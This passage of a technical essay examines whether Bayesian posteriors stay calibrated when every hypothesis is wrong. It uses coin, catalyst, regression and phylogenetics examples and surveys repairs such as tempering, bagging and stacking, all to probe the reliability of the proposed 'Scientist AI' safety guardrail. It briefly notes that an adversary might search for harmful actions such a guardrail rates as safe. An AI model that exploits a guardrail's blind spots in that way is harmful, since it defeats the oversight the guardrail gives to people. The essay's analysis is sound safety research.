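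Some practical questions concern small regions like this, without anyone having used the truth to choose them. Suppose two satellites are heading for a direct hit, and any pass within 20 metres would be a collision. If the posterior for their relative position has a standard deviation of 200 metres in each of two directions, it gives a collision a probability of at most 0.5%, even when the tracking estimate is exactly right. With a standard deviation of 2,000 metres, the maximum is 0.005%. The posterior gives a miss a probability of at least 99.5% in both cases, and worse tracking makes a miss seem more certain.

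A Bayesian can reply that if the prior is correct, 0.5% is right on average, because about one in 200 pairs of satellites with such tracking data will collide. This is the same guarantee as for the 10,000 laboratories, and it doesn't hold if the prior is wrong. Even when it holds, the operators of a pair that will collide see the same 0.5% as everyone else, so they get no warning.

The satellites are also an exception to Bengio's statement to 80,000 Hours that a system with too little data would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. One would expect such probabilities when two theories are equally plausible. But when a harm requires a narrow set of circumstances, a system with too little data spreads its probability over everything else that might happen and gives the harm a probability close to 0. A guardrail with a 1% limit would let the satellites continue on their course.

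Liu and colleagues propose widening Bayesian intervals until they reach their stated coverage for every possible value of the unknown quantity, so that the coverage would hold under any prior. In a simulated regression problem, the adjusted intervals reached their stated coverage even for true values that ordinary Bayesian intervals covered too rarely. The method still assumes that the model gives the correct probabilities for the data under each value. It also has to find the worst case among all values, which is feasible for a regression but not when the search covers every possible theory of the world.

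### When more data does not help

In simple models, more data eventually corrects false confidence. Better tracking, for instance, would reveal that the satellites are about to collide. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that this can fail in models with infinitely many parameters. In their example, someone repeatedly measures a fixed quantity, with random errors whose distribution is symmetric but has an unknown shape. The prior covers the possible values of the quantity and, in a reasonable-looking way, the possible shapes. Yet for some true shapes, the posterior concentrates more and more around wrong values as the measurements accumulate.

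Freedman had found a simpler case in 1963, in which each observation has infinitely many possible outcomes. Even if the prior puts weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, the posterior can converge to something false. In general, the model therefore has to contain hypotheses that are close to the truth in a stronger sense than the ordinary one, such as having a small KL divergence from it.

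A prior that gives positive weight to the exact truth avoids the problem. Bengio and colleagues require realizability and a prior probability above zero for every causal model, so both the merging theorem and Solomonoff's bound apply. The guarantees for P_n depend heavily on whether realizability is plausible.

### Do unrestricted programs include the truth?

Bengio and colleagues put no limit on the length of a causal model, although its prior probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. They argue that the system's model class could therefore include every known scientific model, since the Church–Turing thesis holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

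This is a serious answer to the usual way models fail. The chemists went wrong because neither of their theories included humidity. A list of all possible programs already contains a theory that does, even if no one has thought of it. Solomonoff's bound requires only that some computable distribution generates the data, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls a very weak assumption.

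Known scientific models are approximations, so having them on the list does not show that P* is there too. In his earlier essay, Bengio offered the fallback that the list would include at least the best hypothesis a human could conceive. The system would then predict harm whenever a plausible human theory did. That would be valuable for a guardrail, but it would help least in novel science, where the relevant theory may not have occurred to anyone.

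The length of a theory depends on the language that describes it. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes a simplicity prior over programs as superior to all other priors, but only up to a constant factor, which the choice of language can make enormous. If translating from one language to another takes a program of 10,000 bits, a theory of 1,000 bits in the first could need 11,000 in the second. The number of errors the posterior could make at odds of a million to one would then rise from 50 to about 550. The choice also affects individual answers. When two theories fit the data equally well and one is 20 bits shorter, the exact posterior gives it odds of about a million to one over the other, and another language could make the other theory more probable.

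Defenders can reply that the constant is fixed, so enough data will outweigh it, and that a language full of scientific concepts is a sensible choice. Bengio suggested that the system could describe an existing theory briefly by citing the paper that contains it. Picking out one paper among a million takes only 20 bits, whereas a new theory would have to be spelled out. This should help where existing science is roughly right, but it would make the system slower to favor a new theory where existing science is wrong.

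**No computer can calculate the ideal average.** An exact average over all programs would require knowing which of them eventually produce an answer and which run for ever, and no program can determine this in general. Oakes's construction shows that any forecaster a computer can run fails in some computable world, because another program can run the forecaster and then make its 90% events happen 10% of the time. The ideal average avoids this failure only because no computer can run it. Natural events are unlikely to be arranged against a forecaster in this way, but a person with a copy of a guardrail might search for harmful actions that it rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees.

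A theory that isn't exactly right can still be useful, but its extra loss grows without limit as observations accumulate. If the best available program loses 0.001 bits more per observation than the truth, it loses one extra bit over the first thousand observations and 1,000 extra bits over a million.

**A predictor inside the world.** A complete theory of the world would have to describe the computer that runs the predictor, the answers it gives and what people do with them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this creates difficulties, and they treat each released answer as an outside intervention whose effects the system can predict. They also exclude causal models in which those answers influence the data the system learned from. This avoids a circular definition of P_n, but it doesn't give the system enough computing power to simulate a world containing itself and many other computers.

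The world's size alone does not keep the true theory off the list, since a few equations can govern a very large number of atoms. In his comment on Dawid, Kadane noted that a complete prior has to fix in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible discovery, which he considered beyond human ability. A list of all programs does this in principle without anyone having to imagine the discoveries. In practice, developers would have to limit the programs' length or running time, or let a neural network decide which theories to consider. The list would then no longer contain every computable theory, and it could omit the true one.

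## What happens when no hypothesis in the model is true?

When every hypothesis in the model is false, the ideal posterior P_n usually concentrates, as data accumulates, on the one whose predictions have the lowest log-loss. Its forecasts of more data of the same kind are often still good, but P_n can assign a probability near 100% to false statements about causes, hidden quantities or new conditions.

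### The least wrong theory wins

In the catalyst example, the true success rate is 35% because of humidity, while theory A predicts 80% and theory B predicts 40%. Each success halves the odds of B against A (0.4/0.8), and each failure triples them (0.6/0.2). In natural logarithms, a success lowers the log-odds of B by 0.69 and a failure raises them by 1.10. The average change per trial is therefore

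0.35 × (−0.69) + 0.65 × 1.10 = 0.47

After 100 trials, the odds in favour of B are typically about e^47 to one, or more than 10^20 to one.

This drift equals the difference between the two theories' KL divergences from the truth, which are 0.477 for theory A and 0.005 for theory B. The same holds for any two hypotheses when the observations are independent, so the posterior tends towards the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, which statisticians call the pseudo-true hypothesis. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits this result to Berk (1966) and later papers, including Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012).

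Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. Their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so any probability A loses goes to B. A posterior of 99.99% for B means that B explains the data far better than A does, but B may still explain the data poorly. As Jewson notes, the influence of a prior fades as data accumulates, but more data generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong model.

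White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight-line model to noisy data from a sine curve. As they increased the data from 15 to 50 to 250 points, the posterior's 95% band for the fitted line narrowed, although no straight line can follow the curve. They warn that this makes the stated uncertainty an unreliable basis for decisions, particularly because engineers often use such models to predict conditions they have not observed.

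### Certainty about a fair coin

Two hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and a model with only two hypotheses: that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, or 60%. Each starts with a probability of 50%. The coin favours neither, so one might reasonably expect the probabilities to stay there.

Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Each toss is therefore equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. After n tosses, the log-odds equal 0.405 × (heads − tails). This is a random walk, so its typical distance from zero grows with the number of tosses.

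After 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100. Both hypotheses stay below 95% only if the log-odds lie between −2.94 and 2.94, which requires a difference of no more than 7. Only seven results satisfy this, from 4,997 to 5,003 heads. Each has a probability of about 0.8%, or about 5.6% in total. In the other 94% of runs, one of the two false hypotheses has a posterior probability above 95%. A run with 5,050 heads is ordinary, yet it favours the 60% hypothesis by about 4 × 10^17 to one.

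Longer runs make this worse. According to Yang and Zhu, one hypothesis has more than 99% of the posterior probability in 73% of runs of 1,000 tosses, 91% of runs of 10,000 and 99% of runs of a million.

How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks for the chance of heads on the next toss gets about 60% or 40%, which is only ten percentage points off. Someone who asks whether the coin favours heads gets a nearly certain "yes" in half the runs and a nearly certain "no" in the rest, and both answers are false. A trained predictor Q that reproduced these answers exactly would pass Bengio and colleagues' test of epistemic caution, because it would agree with P_n.

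Exact ties are rare in science, but near-ties cause similar problems until there is a lot of data. If the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth and eventually gets almost all of the posterior. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 60% hypothesis still has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu found that the chance of such an error exceeds 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The problem arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are 40% and 42%, both too low, the posterior settles on the better one without this difficulty.

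If the list included 50%, the posterior would concentrate on it. Adding the missing hypothesis is easy for a coin, but a scientist who is missing a hypothesis usually doesn't know which one to add.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Many scientific models have adjustable parameters, such as a temperature or a reaction rate, and fitting the model gives an interval for each. If the model is wrong, the interval can have the wrong width even when its centre is right.

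Let θ be the unknown quantity and θ† its pseudo-true value. For each observation, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is called the score, and it measures how strongly that observation pulls the estimate up or down. The width of the interval depends on two averages, taken over the true distribution at θ†:

- A is the average curvature of the log-likelihood (minus its second derivative), which measures how sharply the model penalises a move away from θ†.
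- B is the average squared score, which measures how much the pull actually varies from one observation to the next.

With n observations, the log posterior has a curvature of about nA at its peak, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(nA).

Suppose many laboratories repeat the experiment. In each laboratory, the posterior peaks roughly where the scores add up to zero. Near θ†, the sum of the scores falls by about nA for each unit that θ increases, so the peak's distance from θ† is about the sum of the scores at θ† divided by nA. That sum has variance nB across laboratories, so the variance of the peak is about nB/(nA)² = B/(nA²).

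Leaving out the common factor of 1/n, the posterior variance is 1/A, while the real variance between repetitions is B/A². If the model is true, A equals B and the two variances agree. This is part of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which explains why Bayesian intervals usually have correct coverage when the model is true and the sample is large. Jewson explains that, under suitable conditions, the posterior of a wrong model still approaches a normal distribution centred on the pseudo-true value, but with variance 1/A rather than B/A². Because intervals from a wrong model can be poorly calibrated, Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, propose a different posterior whose variance matches the real variation of its estimates in large samples.

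The ratio of the reported standard deviation to the real one is √(A/B). A nominal 95% interval therefore covers θ† with probability

2Φ(1.96 × √(A/B)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of observations doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a model assumes that thermometer readings have a standard deviation of 1 °C when it is really 2 °C. Then A = 1 and B = 4, the interval is half as wide as it should be, and its coverage is 67%, whether the laboratory takes 100 readings or a million.

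A larger mistake about the spread lowers the coverage further. Suppose the data come from a logistic distribution, which has a bell shape with heavier tails than the normal. The model has the right shape and estimates the centre, but it assumes a scale of 1 when the real scale is 4. The formulas give A ≈ 0.12 and B ≈ 0.76, so the posterior variance is about 8 when the real one is about 53. In large samples, nominal 95% intervals cover the true centre only about 56% of the time.

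The same error can make intervals too wide. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports simulations with a model of counts. Ordinary posterior intervals tended to contain the target value too rarely when the counts varied more than the model assumed, and too often when they varied less. A misspecified posterior can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, and its width doesn't show which.

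Simulations also confirm that the shortfall persists in large samples. *Least-false Cox coefficients under affine follow-up contamination* (2026) studies a regression model for survival times, using non-Bayesian intervals with the same 1/A variance. In one case, the theoretical coverage of nominal 95% intervals was 85.3%. The simulated coverage was 85.0% with a sample of 2,000 and 85.3% with a sample of 8,000.

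Coverage in these examples refers to the pseudo-true value. Coverage of the truth can be worse, because if the two values differ, it falls towards zero as data accumulate. Suppose the thermometer really has a standard deviation of 1 °C but reads 0.5 °C too high, which the model ignores. After four readings, the 95% interval contains the true temperature about 83% of the time. After 100 readings, the interval is much narrower but still centred half a degree too high on average, and it contains the true temperature about once in 1,000 times.

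### A regression that chose the wrong models

In the cases so far, the posterior moved towards the pseudo-true hypothesis when there was only one, but this is not guaranteed at realistic sample sizes. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that it can fail to happen in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

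They simulated data points with 50 input variables and one output, tossing a coin to decide whether each point was ordinary or "easy". For ordinary points, the inputs were random and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. For easy points, every input and the output were zero, so about half the data lay exactly on the correct regression line.

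The posterior covered 51 linear models. The smallest used no inputs, the next used only the first, and so on up to all 50. The prior favoured small models, but a uniform prior made no visible difference. The models' only false assumption was that the noise had the same variance at every point. The model with four inputs could represent the true relation between inputs and output exactly. With a noise variance of 1/40, it was the pseudo-true hypothesis, had the lowest squared error and correctly estimated its own average error.

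A Bayesian analysis should have found this model, but the posterior moved towards models with many more inputs. These models fitted the noise in the ordinary points and predicted new data badly. Until there were about 100 data points, the squared error was about three times that of the best model. The posterior was also overconfident, since its actual squared error was larger than it predicted.

Performance recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of inputs to 100. The results suggested, but did not prove, that performance would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. When every point instead had the same noise variance, which made the model correct, the posterior performed very well with either 50 or 100 inputs.

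Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that researchers need to study whether the same thing happens in real data. When the easy points had a small spread instead of being exactly zero, the effect was weaker but did not disappear. One common alternative prior avoided the problem at first, but failed badly when the data had a larger share of easy points. The experiment shows that a standard method can fail in this way, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

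### How averaging can hide the failure

Several bad hypotheses can combine into a good forecast. With the fair coin, if the 40% and 60% hypotheses each have half the posterior, their average forecast is 50%, which is correct. Its log-loss is 0.693 per toss, compared with 0.714 for either hypothesis alone. Someone who looked only at the log-loss would not notice that both hypotheses are false.

Something similar happened in the regression. The large models made nearly the same predictions at the easy points, where all the inputs were zero, and different predictions at the ordinary ones. Their average was therefore very precise at the easy points and less precise at the ordinary ones. No single model on the list could vary its precision in this way, because each assumed constant noise. Compared with the best single model, the average had much lower log-loss at the easy points and somewhat higher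 log-loss at the ordinary ones. Its overall log-loss was lower, even though its predictions at the ordinary points were poor.

By about 90 data points, the average had beaten the best single model by a total of more than 30 units of log-loss. If the model and prior had been right, the chance of such a result would have been less than e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. The low log-loss was therefore evidence that the model or prior was wrong, though a developer who didn't know this could easily have taken it as a sign of success.

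A developer of Scientist AI could make the same mistake if textbook questions served as the easy points. Average log-loss could look very good even while the system answered harder questions worse than the best single theory. Scoring each kind of question separately would reveal this, as would comparing the system's actual errors with the errors it forecast.

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if the averaged forecast is likely to differ substantially from every hypothesis in the model over a range of sample sizes, and "benign" otherwise. Bad misspecification cannot arise if the model contains every mixture of its hypotheses. As a repair, they propose giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule.

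### Evolutionary trees

Biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees by comparing the DNA or proteins of living species. A Bayesian analysis combines each possible tree with a model of how sequences change over time and gives each one a posterior probability. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* points out that all models of sequence change are misspecified because the real processes are so complicated.

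The resulting probabilities are often extreme. Yang and Zhu recall that the first analysis of this kind gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 99.99% from 739 DNA positions. Biologists now commonly print the probability of a grouping only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Some of these probabilities must be too high, since the same data can support conflicting trees when biologists use a different model of sequence change or analyse proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

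Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, compared posterior probabilities with bootstrap percentages. The bootstrap repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data and counts how often each grouping reappears. On real protein sequences, posterior probabilities reached 100% for groupings that reappeared in only about 80% of resamples. This comparison cannot show which number is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true tree and a bootstrap percentage is not the probability that a grouping is correct.

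Simulations avoid that difficulty. Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species from a known tree, with some positions changing faster than others. They then analysed the data with a model in which every position changes at the same rate. The true tree was only slightly better than its two rivals, because its internal branch was very short.

Confident errors became much more common when the simulated datasets grew from 1,000 DNA positions to 10,000. The share of datasets in which the true tree received a probability below 1% rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, and the share in which a wrong tree received more than 99% rose from 3.8% to 16.6%. Enough data would eventually favor the true tree, but Yang and Zhu found that the risk of confident errors extended beyond the range from 1,000 to 100,000 positions.

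They also simulated four species that had all split from each other at once, so the three trees on the list were equally wrong. With enough data, one of the three received nearly all the probability, as in the coin example. The favored tree varied from dataset to dataset.

By contrast, *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* describes earlier simulations in which the assumptions held, with priors that exactly matched the conditions that generated the data. The average posterior probability then accurately predicted the share of correct inferences, as expected from the theory of calibration.

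It is less certain how much of the overconfidence in real studies has this cause. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring DNA positions change together, so the data contain less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu doubt this explanation because the problem should then be worse in protein-coding DNA, but non-coding DNA tends to give more extreme probabilities. They present their own explanation as a likely major factor but do not claim to have proved it for any particular tree.

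A Bayesian could also reply that the calculation was right and the user made the mistake of leaving the true hypothesis out of the model. Yang and Zhu accept that this position may be legitimate. But it wouldn't protect a chemist who relied on a false "99%". Telling biologists to use the correct model doesn't help much either, because they have spent three decades building elaborate models of sequence change and still get suspiciously certain results.

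### When predictions remain usable

A wrong model can still forecast well. The logarithmic bound on total error from Solomonoff's theory doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Whatever data arrive, the Bayesian average's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w). So if the best hypothesis is nearly right, the average will forecast nearly as well as that hypothesis over the long run.

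Theory B predicts a success rate of 40% when the truth is 35%, so it loses only 0.005 per trial. A chemist who uses it to decide how much catalyst to order for the same laboratory will do fairly well. But the theory could fail in a drier laboratory because it doesn't account for humidity.

A small KL divergence limits the average error over the questions that produced the data. A divergence of 0.005 means the predicted and true probabilities differ by at most about five percentage points on average. But the error on rare questions can be large even when the average is small.

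Suppose theory C is exactly right about 99.9% of questions. The other 0.1% concern new compounds, and for these it gives only 1% to the true answer. The log-loss on an answer given 1% is 4.6, so theory C's KL divergence is 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046, even smaller than theory B's. Theory D gives a cautious 50% for new compounds but is slightly wrong about familiar ones, so its divergence is 0.01. After 10,000 representative observations, the odds typically favour theory C by about e^54, or 10^23 to one. The posterior then concentrates on the theory that is confidently wrong about new compounds, because that theory predicts familiar ones a little better.

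A wrong model can also be miscalibrated about things that nobody observes directly. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) simulates reconstructing a field from noisy measurements with a model that cannot represent part of the field. If the model estimates the noise level from the data, it can count the missing structure as noise. Its intervals for the measurements then remain about right, but its intervals for the field become far too narrow.

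In those simulations, coverage of the field fell from 85% to 55% when the missing structure added only 32% to the variance. Coverage of the measurements barely changed, so anyone who tested the model only on measurements would have concluded it was well calibrated. More measurements made coverage of the field worse for the same amount of misspecification.

Whether an error matters can also depend on the true state of the world. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* explains that an oversimplified model typically leads to the wrong evolutionary tree, even with unlimited data, when the true tree has long branches separated by a short internal one. The same model might give the right answer for a tree with a different shape, but biologists cannot tell in advance whether it will without knowing something about the tree.

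### Would a richer model solve the problem?

Defenders of Scientist AI can reply that most of these examples use very restrictive models. If a system considered every possible program, the best one would probably be extremely close to the truth even if none were exactly right. Those programs would include some in which noise varies between data points and others in which DNA positions change at different rates.

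This is a strong reply to the coin and catalyst examples, in which one more hypothesis would have been enough. It may also answer the regression example. A program can toss a simulated coin and then run one of two other programs, so a list of all programs includes mixtures of the theories on it. That should in principle rule out Grünwald and van Ommen's bad misspecification. However, the code for a mixture contains both programs, so a prior that favours short programs gives the mixture little weight at the start.

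Their experiment also shows that a larger model isn't always better. Doubling the inputs from 50 to 100 prolonged the failure, because it added many hypotheses but none in which the noise differed between easy and ordinary points. A single extra parameter that allowed this difference would have been more useful. A very rich class of hypotheses would include it, but a developer who has to limit the search might add hypotheses that don't help. Jewson likewise cautions that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models.

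Developers can't easily check directly whether the remaining error is small. A forecaster's average log-loss is the sum of the unavoidable randomness in the world and the KL divergence between the truth and its forecasts. Developers can measure the total but usually don't know how much comes from each. If a system gives reactions a 60% chance and they occur 60% of the time, the remaining uncertainty could come from chance or from a cause that no theory on the list contains, and only a better theory would show which.

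One useful check on a model is to simulate new data from it after fitting and compare them with the real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* did this for a family of horseflies and found that simulated trees differed slightly from the inferred ones in the relative lengths of their branches, which revealed a fault in the model. Estimates of all the parameters had looked good in a separate calibration test, but the model itself generated the data for that test, and such tests can find errors in a calculation without showing that the model describes the world.

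If a system's 99% answers often fell to 1% as data arrived, its developers would have good reason to doubt the model. A posterior that gives a hypothesis 99% implies only about a 1% chance that later data will ever bring that hypothesis down to 1%. In the coin example, such reversals happen again and again if the tosses continue for long enough. Stable answers would be weaker evidence in the model's favour, because a wrong model can also produce them, as when the catalyst posterior settles on theory B and stays there.

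Developers could also add theories of a very different kind and see whether the confident answers change. If the probability that a compound is stable fell from 99% to 60% when the system began to consider a new class of mechanisms, the original 99% would have depended on an incomplete list of theories. An answer that changed little after many such additions would deserve more trust, although the test could only include theories that a person or a search program had produced.

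The most direct evidence would come from experiments in conditions that the data do not cover. If a rich model contains something close to the truth, its confident answers should still be correct when chemists make the new compounds or move the catalyst to a drier laboratory. If its answers are accurate only in familiar conditions, the model probably summarizes the data well without capturing the mechanism behind them.

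## Can the Bayesian update be repaired for a wrong model?

Statisticians have several ways to change Bayes' rule to reduce the errors it causes when every hypothesis is false. Some widen the posterior until its intervals have the stated coverage, and others search for the mixture of hypotheses that forecasts best. These methods can work well for questions like those in the data, but they do much less to reduce confident errors on questions the data don't cover. They also all replace the ideal posterior P_n with a different target.

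### Giving the data less weight

The simplest repair raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below one:

new probability ∝ prior × likelihood^w

Raising the likelihood to a power w before multiplying by the prior gives a tempered posterior. Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and w = 0 gives back the prior. At w = 0.5, 100 observations count for as much as 50.

One justification for this rule doesn't require a true model. As Jewson explains, the ordinary posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

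(average log-loss of the hypotheses on the data, weighted by q) + KL(q, prior)

The first term favours hypotheses that fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The power w multiplies the first term, so it sets the weight on fitting the data relative to staying close to the prior.

For the thermometer that is noisier than its model assumes, the curvature A was 1 and the average squared score B was 4, so the posterior variance (1/A) was a quarter of the real variance (B/A²). Tempering changes the posterior variance to 1/(wA) and leaves the real variance almost unchanged in large samples. The two are equal when w = A/B, which is 1/4 here. The 95% interval then doubles in width, and its coverage rises from 67% to 95%.

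When there are several unknown quantities, A and B are matrices, and Jewson points out that a single power generally can't correct every interval. For example, if the laboratory also measures pressure with a gauge that the model describes correctly, a power of 1/4 makes the pressure interval twice as wide as it should be.

Tempering also leaves the posterior centred on the same wrong value. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high, the estimate will still be half a degree too high. In the catalyst example, with a power of 1/4, it takes four times as many trials for theory B to reach the same odds, but the forecast still settles at 40% when the truth is 35%. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that the choice of power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples.

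A fixed power doesn't prevent false certainty about the fair coin either. At w = 0.1, one of the two false hypotheses still gets more than 95% of the probability in about 47% of runs of 10,000 tosses, and this share grows with longer runs. A power that shrinks as 1/√n would prevent this, because the typical log-odds would stay near 0.4 however long the run. But Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, show that once the power shrinks roughly that fast, the posterior mean stops following a normal distribution in large samples. At that rate, the prior shifts the estimate by about as much as the random error in the data does.

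### Choosing the power

Some methods choose w to match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, and others aim directly at coverage in repeated samples. SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen proposed for their failing regression, chooses w by predictive performance. For each candidate w, it goes through the data in order, updating on the observations so far and scoring its prediction of the next one. It then keeps the w with the lowest total loss.

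SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately and averages the losses, rather than scoring the averaged forecast. In the regression, that forecast had a very low log-loss even though the hypotheses it averaged were poor. According to White and colleagues, SafeBayes chooses a lower power when the model is severely misspecified.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that statisticians can't simply give the power a prior and estimate it from the same data as the other parameters. They set aside calibration data and choose the power for one of two goals, covering the pseudo-true value or forecasting single new observations. The best power can differ between the two. Their method outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference on simulated test data and found optimal or nearly optimal settings in a large text-analysis problem.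 It assumes that the training, calibration and future test data all come from the same distribution.

### Changing the loss

Because log-loss has no upper limit, a single faulty reading can dominate the posterior. Generalized Bayes allows a different loss:

new probability ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss on the data)

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. One option that Lee and colleagues consider is the β-loss with β = 2, which depends on the probability density of a reading rather than its logarithm. If one hypothesis gives a reading a density of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001, the second hypothesis has a log-loss 6.9 higher than the first, but a β-loss only about 0.001 higher.

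A loss that nearly ignores an odd reading is useful when the reading comes from a broken thermometer. In novel science, though, the odd reading may be the first sign of an unknown mechanism, and with such a loss the posterior would barely move away from the theory that the reading contradicts.

Changing the loss can also change the answer. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* fits a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, to data from a geometric distribution with a mean of 1. The pseudo-true mean is 1 under log-loss but 1.5 under a loss that compares the probabilities of neighbouring counts. After 1,000 observations, a correctly calibrated 95% interval for the pseudo-true mean of 1.5 would almost always exclude the real mean of 1.

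The scale of the new loss is arbitrary too. Multiplying it by ten doesn't change the best-fitting value, but it makes the posterior much narrower. In the Poisson example, intervals under the new loss have 43% coverage at w = 1 and reach 95% at w = 1/12. The same paper tests this sensitivity on simulated grids whose sites each take one of three states, using a model that omits a preference for one state. With 150 grids per dataset, coverage was 94.8% at the calibrated power, 99.8% at a quarter of that power and 67.8% at four times that power.

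### Correcting the width

A sandwich correction sets the posterior variance to B/A², using estimates of A and B from the data. (The name comes from the matrix formula, in which B stands between two copies of the inverse of A.) This can correct all the intervals at once. It becomes impractical for very large models because B has a row and a column for every parameter, which means 10^18 entries for a network with a billion weights.

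Wang and colleagues get the same variance without an explicit correction. They start from the condition that a certain function of the data averages to zero at the target value. For each candidate value, they weight the observations as equally as possible while making the weighted average exactly zero. The product of these weights replaces the likelihood. A poor candidate needs very uneven weights, which have a small product. How uneven they must be depends on the scatter of the data, so the posterior's width comes from the data rather than from the model's assumption about noise.

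One test of the method used the logistic model with the wrong scale and drew 500 datasets of 50 observations each. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true centre 55% of the time, and the repaired intervals covered it 92% of the time. The repair removed most of the shortfall, and in theory coverage reaches the full 95% only as the sample grows. The test was favourable to the method because the model had the right centre and only its spread was wrong.

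Another of their simulations used a grid of measurements in which vertical neighbours influenced each other more than horizontal ones, while the model assumed equal influence. As the grid grew from 20 × 20 to 70 × 70, the ordinary intervals' coverage of the shared parameter fell from 90% to 18%, while the repaired intervals' coverage stayed between 90% and 92%. But the two methods have different pseudo-true targets here, and their intervals had nearly the same average width, so the width correction can't explain most of the difference in coverage.

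Bagging is another way to widen a posterior. It draws many bootstrap resamples of the data, computes the ordinary posterior for each, and averages them:

bagged posterior = (1/K) × (posterior from resample 1 + … + posterior from resample K)

Its variance is about 1/A + B/A², which is the ordinary posterior variance plus the variation between resamples. For the thermometer, this is 5 instead of the correct 4, so a 95% interval has about 97% coverage. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be and coverage is about 99%.

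Bagging works particularly well for the fair coin. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior puts practically all its probability on the 60% hypothesis. About 84% of resamples contain more heads than tails, so the bagged posterior gives that hypothesis a probability of about 84%. With bagging, one of the two false hypotheses gets a probability above 95% in only about 10% of runs, compared with 94% under Bayes' rule.

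Two papers apply bagging to a newer method that, like Scientist AI, starts from a predictor. The predictor repeatedly simulates future observations, and the values of the quantity of interest computed from these simulations form a posterior. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows that this posterior can narrow around the right value and still have the wrong width, and that conclusions about extreme values are especially sensitive to errors in the predictor. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) finds poor uncertainty estimates even when the predictor is only mildly wrong, and reports that bagging restores calibration. But bagging only resamples existing observations, so it can't show how a result would change with data on new compounds.

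### Scoring the averaged forecast

Stacking accepts that all the models may be false and looks for the best way to combine them. It chooses weights a_1 to a_K, which can't be negative and add up to one, to maximise

Σ_i log(a_1 × p_1(y_i) + … + a_K × p_K(y_i))

Here p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after training on the other observations. For the fair coin, stacking gives the 40% and 60% hypotheses about half the weight each, so the forecast is close to the correct 50%. For the catalyst, the true rate of 35% is below both theories' predictions, so no mixture of them can reach it, and the best one puts all the weight on theory B.

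McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, extend this idea to any set of hypotheses with a prior. Their method differs from Bayes' rule in what it averages:

- **Bayes' rule** minimises the average of the hypotheses' log-losses, plus KL(q, prior)/n.
- **A predictively oriented posterior** minimises the log-loss of the hypotheses' averaged forecast, plus KL(q, prior)/n.

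The log-losses are averages per observation, so the prior term disappears in both cases as n grows. The first quantity is then smallest when all the weight is on the single best hypothesis. The second is smallest at the best mixture, which generally contains several hypotheses unless one of them is true. McLatchie and colleagues prove that their posterior converges to the best mixture, so more data doesn't push it towards false certainty about one hypothesis.

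They interpret each hypothesis's weight as the share of the data it describes best, not the probability that it is true. Suppose the catalyst succeeds 80% of the time on dry days and 40% on humid ones, and half the days are dry. The posterior gives theories A and B half the weight each and forecasts 60%, which matches the average success rate but is too low on dry days and too high on humid ones. More trials would leave the even split unchanged, although a chemist might read it as a sign that more data would settle the matter.

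These posteriors are also hard to compute, because they have no explicit formula. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates them by sampling m hypotheses at a time. Its bound on the forecast error has three parts. The first is the error of the best mixture, which more data and computing don't reduce. The second shrinks as the number of observations n grows, at a rate of about log(n)/√n under suitable conditions, and the third shrinks as 1/m.

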